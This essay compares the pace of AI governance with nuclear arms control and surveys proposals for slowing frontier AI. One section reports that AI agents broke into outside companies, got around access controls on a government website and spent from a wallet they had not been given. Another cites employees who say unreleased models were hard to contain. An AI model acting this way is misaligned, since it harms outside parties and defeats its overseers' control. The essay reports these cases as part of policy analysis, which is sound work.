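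In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

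METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. The second reason is sound, but it depends on months of use, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it when deciding whether to release the model.

In its November review of the next report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, even if they had crossed the early warning threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

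METR's reviews have become more thorough, but they are still published late. METR published the November review almost four months after the date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had built stronger ones. If capability doubles every four months, a company's best model may be twice as capable as the reviewed one by the time the review comes out.

Evaluators are also running out of tests hard enough for the newest models. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could barely measure Claude Mythos Preview. METR has since added longer tasks.

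Government institutes have a different problem. They depend on companies' cooperation, so even skilled staff may be unable to test the most advanced models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and it has become one of the most capable testers. But White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing.

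### Incidents involving AI agents

OpenAI's own records provide rare evidence of how long AI failures can go undiscovered or undisclosed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, OpenAI set up a public page to list unauthorised actions by its models. By 16 October 2026 the page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

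In one case that OpenAI classed as critical, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another case, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, which OpenAI found out about in September. In both cases the agent's written reasoning included doubts about going ahead, so a monitor reading it at the time might have caught the problem.

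The most recent incident happened on 6 October and became public ten days later. This much shorter delay doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's monitoring improved, because the list can only include recent incidents that were discovered quickly. An October incident that took three months to discover could not have appeared on it until January.

OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its automated grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing. None of these steps required a scientific breakthrough. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had the warnings and some of the remedies in time, and it delayed because of its priorities.

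### What employees fear

Some employees of frontier AI companies think safety work is falling behind. Several told Madison Mills of Axios that their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that those executives would put profits first. Her sources said unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher predicted that if companies keep building models until they are smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

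These sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen models that outsiders can't examine, and their account fits the incidents OpenAI has published. The companies have made some concessions to these concerns. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again even if that put it at a disadvantage.

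### Whether the response is catching up

On a hopeful reading of these four years, the slowest part is over. Founding an institute, training evaluators and agreeing on what a safety report should contain take time, but that work doesn't have to be repeated from scratch. The next law can copy an existing one, and there is now somewhere to report the next incident. OpenAI's disclosures, METR's criticisms and the accord's deadlines would have been hard to imagine in 2022.

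But when capability grows faster, the response has to arrive sooner just to stay equally far behind. Suppose a response used to take 24 months while capability doubled every 7 months, and now takes 12 months while capability doubles every 4. Capability used to grow about 11-fold before the response arrived. It now grows 8-fold, because the faster pace offsets most of the benefit of halving the delay.

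So far the new institutions have also been better at finding problems than at making anyone fix them. METR can call a company's evidence inadequate but can't delay a release. The accord has no penalties, and the strictest American audit law doesn't take effect until 2028. The most important measure is the remaining risk, and nobody can say with much confidence whether it is lower than in 2022, because both the dangers and the protections have grown.

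### Whether speed caused the lag

Governments can also be slow to regulate technologies that change more slowly than AI. The European Commission proposed its data protection law, the GDPR, in January 2012, and it took effect 76 months later, in May 2018. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will have taken 79 months. These two laws suggest that European lawmaking takes about six and a half years whether or not the technology is changing quickly.

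Governments have also moved fast when they wanted to. China's rules took four months, and Biden's order came within a year of ChatGPT. Much of the later delay came from decisions that could have gone differently, such as Newsom's veto and Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Commercial interests often favoured delay. European banks, for example, welcomed the postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, as Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. But some people who wanted the act changed were not trying to avoid it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act regulates too much and complains that Brussels postponed the rules without fixing them.

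The speed of AI progress directly caused some of the failures. It left the EU's first draft without rules for the most important kind of AI, made a threshold of 10^26 operations obsolete and made METR's tests too easy. It also made every political delay matter more. The veto of SB 1047 delayed California's first frontier AI law by 12 months. In that time, capability grows 8-fold if it doubles every 4 months, but only 1.4-fold if it doubles every two years.

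Politics and commercial interest therefore explain most of the length of the delay, but the speed of AI progress explains most of why it was dangerous. If progress had been slower, the same delay would have been less dangerous, but legislatures might also have taken longer to act. The White House asked companies for outside auditors only after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, and with slower progress those break-ins might have happened years later.

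## How long nuclear weapons went without effective governance

Four years of AI policy is too short a record to show whether fast technology causes slow governance, but nuclear weapons provide a record of more than 80 years. They arrived suddenly in August 1945, when American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States put its nuclear programme under civilian control within a year or so, but took about 17 years to start fitting locks to its weapons and nearly 27 to agree on binding limits with the Soviet Union.

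### From Hiroshima to the first arms limits

| Date | Event | Years after Hiroshima | US warheads that year | Soviet warheads that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 | 170 | 1 |
| November 1952 | The United States tests the first thermonuclear device | 7 | 841 | 50 |
| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins work | 12 | 5,543 | 660 |
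| June 1962 | President Kennedy orders locks for weapons in Europe | 17 | 25,540 | 3,300 |
| August 1963 | Three nuclear powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 | 28,133 | 4,200 |
| March 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 25 | 26,008 | 11,600 |
| May 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign their first arms limits | 27 | 26,516 | 14,500 |

The American figures come from declassified records, including the US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outside estimates, such as those in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Between 1949 and 1962 the American stockpile doubled about every 22 months. The bombs also became more powerful. The 1952 thermonuclear device, which released energy by fusing hydrogen, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

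### The Baruch Plan

Some scientists saw the problem before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, but neither did. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, predicted that the United States and Britain would stay ahead for three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

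In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department endorsed a plan by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was chaired by David Lilienthal, a senior public official. The panel thought inspections alone would not stop a state from secretly making bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

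Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to negotiate at the United Nations, made the plan tougher. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that Acheson's committee had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything, which would have let the Americans learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the deal. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both immediately.

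Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and only then discuss enforcement. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto any further step in the Security Council.

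In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that the Baruch Plan had several problems, any of which might have been enough to defeat it. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would certainly not have given it up. American leaders wanted to keep the bomb because they were sending their soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe. Better diplomacy could not have solved the inspection problem either, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb.

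### Control at home

Governing the American programme was much easier. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. Congress then spent nearly a year arguing over who should run the programme. It rejected a bill the Army had helped draft, because many scientists and legislators thought the bill gave the military too much power (The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The law Truman signed on 1 August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army the following January.

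Congress could act so quickly because the government already owned the factories, the laboratories and the bombs, and needed no other country's consent. But the law achieved less than its supporters hoped, because presidents moved most of the weapons back into military custody during the 1950s. Zaidi and Dafoe say the argument over the law also hurt the effort at international control, by using up time and energy that scientists could have spent on the Baruch Plan and by turning the issue partisan.

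### Locks and the hotline

The United States took 17 years to order locks for its nuclear weapons partly because the first bombs had less need of them. Crews could insert the nuclear core shortly before use, and the Atomic Energy Commission stored the cores itself. The danger grew in the 1950s, when the United States moved complete weapons to Europe and mounted some on its allies' aircraft. In 1960 members of Congress visited European bases and found that a lone American sentry might be the only barrier between an allied pilot and a nuclear bomb. Kennedy ordered electronic locks in June 1962. The delay was therefore less than ten years if measured from when this danger arose.

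In October 1962, American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war. During the crisis, Washington took about 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. In August 1963, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after negotiating on and off since 1958.

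The fright evidently helped the three countries agree, but only on what was easiest to accept. The test ban reduced radioactive fallout but let them all continue testing underground. The United States carried out 198 tests from 1960 to 1964 and 230 from 1965 to 1969.

### Treaties between rivals

The superpowers found it easier to restrict other countries than themselves. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973 (Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*). Both superpowers disliked this prospect, and in 1968 they signed a treaty under which other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. Of the states on McNamara's list, only China and probably Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973, and four have never built them. The treaty deserves some of the credit, although McNamara's forecast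 may also have been too gloomy.

The arms limits of 1972 became possible after two changes. First, the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. Zaidi and Dafoe name equal strength as one of the few circumstances that might have led to agreement in 1946. Second, each side could now count the other's missile silos by satellite, without sending inspectors.

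The 1972 limits applied to missile launchers rather than warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both learned to put several warheads on one missile. The American stockpile had fallen from its peak of 31,255 in 1967 to 25,830 in 1971 without any treaty. It then rose to 28,537 by 1974, two years after the limits. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it passed 40,700, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

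If governance counts as effective only once a treaty makes the superpowers get rid of weapons, it took 42 years, from 1945 to 1987, when they first agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that even the later treaties did not require the superpowers to destroy the warheads themselves. Most of the reduction in weapons came in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

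Progress in governing nuclear weapons can also be reversed. New START, the most recent treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counts about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, down from about 70,300 in 1986. But the number available for military use is rising again.

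### Whether the sudden arrival caused the delay

Congress and the public had no chance to prepare for the atomic bomb, which is the strongest evidence that suddenness mattered. Most Americans learned of the bomb from the news about Hiroshima, and a second country had one only four years later. In those years politicians had to decide at the same time who should control the weapon at home, what to offer the Soviet Union and how to defend Europe.

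But governments had a proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, seven months after Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved it. The build-up of the 1950s was also gradual enough for the American and Soviet governments to see it coming. If surprise had been the main obstacle, agreement should have become easier as the surprise wore off. Instead, the American stockpile grew 150-fold between 1949 and 1962.

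The shock may even have made bold proposals possible. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that people take radical ideas seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems in crisis. Both were true in 1946, when the only nuclear power officially offered to give up its bombs to an international body. Some of the support was shallow, though, since Baruch and his team backed international control only on terms that required very little sacrifice from the United States.

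Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that it is too simple to say Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of those involved thought they could not stop it. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 partly to promote civilian nuclear power and draw attention away from military uses of nuclear technology.

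Secrecy about the bomb did more harm than the suddenness of its arrival. It kept most legislators from thinking about the bomb in advance, yet the Soviet Union still learned how to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets the design. The US government published a general account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

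Secrecy also made some Americans overconfident. As late as 1948, Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to an automobile. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to bargain it away. More openness might have corrected that mistake, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

Rivalry and distrust therefore explain most of the superpowers' delay in governing nuclear weapons. The speed of the build-up affected how much danger accumulated during that delay. If the American stockpile had taken twice as long to double after 1949, it would have reached about 2,100 warheads in 1962 instead of 25,540. That many could still have destroyed every large Soviet city, so a slower build-up would have reduced the danger much less than it reduced the number of weapons.

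### Near-accidents and what survival proves

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but several accidents and false alarms nearly caused disasters. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two thermonuclear bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

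Treaties did not end these incidents. In November 1979 an American training program made a large Soviet attack appear on real warning screens. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. The 1972 limits covered how many missiles each side had, but not how quickly it could launch them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 warheads are still ready for use at short notice.

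This is a state hazard, since a false alarm can happen on any day that missiles are on alert. The absence of nuclear war so far puts only a loose upper limit on how large the risk has been. The table shows the chance of avoiding nuclear war at different constant levels of yearly risk.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war from 1945 to 1972 | Chance of no war from 1945 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
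| 0.1% | 97% | 92% |
| 1% | 76% | 44% |
| 3% | 44% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.02% |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war make a yearly risk of 10% very hard to believe, but they fit a risk of 1% quite well. At 1% a year, the chance of war in the 27 years before the first arms limits would have been about one in four. A war that killed everyone would have left nobody to make this calculation, which is another reason not to take much comfort from survival. But most possible nuclear wars would have left survivors, so the absence of war is still real evidence against a high yearly risk.

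Near-accidents are ambiguous too, because some safeguard or person prevented a disaster each time, which an optimist can take as evidence that backups work. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less optimistic after examining the American record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that complicated systems failed in ways their designers had not foreseen, and that extra safety devices sometimes caused new failures. In October 1962, for example, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

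### What carries over to AI

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to it as a model. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Three differences affect how much time governments have.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that bombs need rare materials. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build enormous plants to process it. The need for these materials also slowed every later nuclear power and gave inspectors something physical to count. A copied AI model is ready to run on suitable computers. The closest equivalent to uranium is the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation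 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this is a weak and temporary substitute, because people smuggle chips, China will learn to make better ones, and improved methods reduce how many a developer needs. Export controls may therefore delay the spread of AI, but they can't prevent it permanently.

That argument is stronger for AI models that already exist than for the next ones, since training a leading model still takes a huge number of chips. But it means a 27-year delay would be much riskier with AI. Open models now trail the best ones by four to six months, whereas the second nuclear power took four years to follow the first.

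A second difference is ownership. Congress could settle within a year who controlled the bomb because the state owned the whole programme. Private companies in several countries build most AI and sell it to people who would object to losing it. Governments therefore have to regulate a working industry, which is harder than reorganising their own laboratories. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe also listed openness as a difference, because AI research was largely public. The comparison has since become closer, because companies now keep their strongest models and many of their methods secret.

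The third difference is that photographs of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons plain, while the case that people could lose control of AI depends more on argument. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did little visible damage. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that a spectacular shock made radical proposals respectable, supporters of AI treaties may struggle to win similar support until something much worse than those break-ins happens. They may also have more time to prepare than supporters of nuclear control had, since AI has been improving in public for years.

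Some people who reject nuclear institutions as a blueprint still find the history useful. Röhrlich disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was, and governments had to negotiate it. She also observes that states adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly concludes that partial measures may be more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this history is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

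The nuclear rivals also had a reason to accept limits that AI developers may lack. Once a country could be sure of striking back after any attack, extra warheads added little to its security, so it lost little by accepting a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. If each improvement keeps bringing an economic or military advantage, countries that sign a limit on AI will give up more than the signatories did in 1972, and they will have more reason to cheat.

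## Whether anyone can slow the pace, and what slowing would set off

A government that wants to slow AI has to limit something outsiders can check, such as how companies use their chips, which models they allow to do research, or how capable their next models may be. Any such limit leaves other ways to make progress, and rival companies and countries may not hold back.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei would first have each leading company give independent evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, so that they could watch training as well as test finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Finally, democratic governments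 would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports to China.

In November Amodei outlined a law based on this plan. Michael Parekh (2026) summarises the proposal in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A company that produced such a model every four months would be unable to use its newest one for this work 50 to 75% of the time. With Anthropic's own 14-day wait, that share would be about 12%.

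To enforce the wait, evaluators would need to know what each new model was working on. Anthropic's version exempts safety and security work, so a company under a similar rule could disguise capability research as safety research. It could also improve its models in steps too small to count as significant. And evaluators can publish only what the company allows, although METR could still share its main conclusions after Anthropic's redactions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material.

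### Four ways to slow American companies

In August the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for the United States. It would start with the simplest and move towards the hardest to run, but would choose only one of two of them, either minimum shares of computing power or an age limit on research models.

| Rule | What auditors must check | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: all computing power in use serves customers | That no chips are training new models | Stockpile training data before the pause |
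| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Where the computing power goes | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
| Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | What newer models are doing | Pass off AI research as other work |
| A cap on assessed risk, for example 1% a month | Nearly everything an employee can see | Press the assessors for low estimates |

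The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from separating safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and then have to give the results to its rivals. But researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%.

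Auditors would need detailed records of how a company uses its chips. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures, but it dropped a planned check by METR of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

The age limit has the most effect when progress is fastest. If capability doubles every four months, the newest model is 4.8 times as capable as one from nine months ago. If it doubles every two years, the newest model is only 1.3 times as capable. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them to build better ones.

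The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be best if assessors did it well, because it would reward companies for withdrawing a dangerous model or choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down. But 1% a month is a very high risk; American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would also have to put numbers on a risk that nobody has measured, which METR's reviews so far don't attempt. A hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder, but violations are easier to prove.

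### Limits tied to measured capability

*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and other developers would follow. The plan works only if the tests keep up with the models.

Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI and its rivals relies on perplexity instead. Companies would agree not to train a model that predicts text better than a set level until they reached a safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. His scale uses the logarithm of perplexity, and lower numbers mean better prediction. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) gives 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

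There may be little time to agree on a limit. The figure fell by less than 0.10 between GPT-3.5 and the end of 2025, so it must have fallen by at least 0.16 in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two months.

Companies split text into units differently, so an outside body would have to measure every model the same way. It would also have to check for cheating. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the training data and retrain a model to expose subtler ones.

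A company could also speed up without cheating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods, then make a jump by using them all at once when the limit rose. If someone stole those methods, a rival could make the jump first.

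Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it would slow some progress and give developers a shared standard to improve. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers a limit on perplexity to one on computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Limiting both would be harder to evade than limiting either alone.

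### Racing inside the rules

Companies look for gaps in rules because they still gain by getting ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

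In Gan's main scenario, the three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the single research share that maximises their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk, and each company's neglect of the danger to the others explains the rest. If the starting risk is 25%, competition for the prize explains 44% of the difference.

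These figures partly reflect Gan's assumptions. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strong the competition must be to make them do so. The 69-month figure also requires an extreme rule: by his formula, the research share would have to fall from 50% to about 0.06%. AI would keep advancing mainly because total computing power doubled every six months, a 2,900-fold increase overall. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that growth while companies did almost no capability research.

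Gan's point about one company slowing alone depends less on exact numbers. If one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. An audit that leaves speed unrestricted doesn't remove the incentive to race either, so the White House accord has no effect on pace in his model. Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove that incentive, because nobody could get ahead, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

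### The American lead over China

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, and Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12. Both figures are judgements, but they are compatible with the British estimate that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best models by 4 to 6 months.

If American companies halted, the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the present lead. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones and use methods discovered in the United States, so they would have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, represents this as

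follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and copying contributes less. In Gan's example, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. But he chose the settings to reproduce a six-month lag and a one-year catch-up, so the model doesn't independently confirm either estimate.

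A follower with the same lag but as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Export controls on chips could therefore give the United States more time to slow down, and so could better security. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China might get superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If companies spent a slowdown improving their security, the United States could end up further ahead.

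In Gan's model, if a foreign rival keeps racing, the age limit and the risk cap both lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. Both rules concentrate the delay late in takeoff, when the rival can catch up to the leader's very capable systems, whereas minimum shares of computing power spread the delay out. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule may therefore be a poor choice unless China also slows down.

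### Agreements that become harder to verify

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year at most by slowing down without other countries, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only at audited sites and publish their research.

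The most obvious way to cheat would be to train a model in a secret data centre. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to start tracking chips before any agreement, and to develop ways of modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Its plan also includes a threat to destroy computing power if the deal collapses, since a country could otherwise use accumulated chips to speed up AI development suddenly.

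Gan asks how long such a pause could last. Each country needs enough time to discover a secret advance and respond before it becomes decisive. In his example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a trailing country would need to reach the leader's level by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later.

As that time shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months:

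| Conditions | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

Plan A needs a 60-month pause. The exact dates depend on values Gan assumed for what each country stands to gain, but the basic problem comes from growth in computing power, which shortens the catch-up time. If both countries also stopped adding chips, this growth would no longer shorten it, though secretly discovered methods still could.

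The model counts only the money spent on monitoring. It leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military and commercial secrets, a concern that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Equal strength helped the superpowers accept limits on missiles in 1972, but in Gan's model it makes a pause on AI harder to maintain, because a country that cheats doesn't first have to close a gap.

### Reactions to the proposals

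Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on. He changed his mind in September. According to Parekh, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax.

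Support in principle has not produced a common rule. By October Altman was presenting three proposals for pacing to employees, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every developer to agree. OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow the same standards. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says democratic governments should decide the pace, but 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman's November essay on limiting superintelligence doesn't mention government involvement.

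The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting its leaders set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. His objection is a good reason to put limits into law, but it isn't an argument against having them.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restriction and doubt that such limits are needed. The case for pacing rests on unmeasured benefits, but so does their case for resilience, because resilience helps little if people permanently lose control of AI.

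Other critics want to go further than Amodei, who considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that developers should stop all training until they agree on rules. In the same discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman warns that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. A halt could therefore last much longer than its supporters intend, or end because of political pressure rather than evidence.

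President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress has done little. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Congress to be more active once Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may resist. The administration has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't commit either country to slowing down.

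### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has started working with them, and the White House accord encourages similar steps |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic waits 14 days, but no law requires it |
| Delays to training | Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI reports a pause in September |
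| Minimum shares of computing power, an age limit on research models or a cap on assessed risk | Not adopted |
| A shared limit on capability | OpenAI has proposed one, but developers haven't agreed on a level |
| An agreement between the United States and China to slow down | None |

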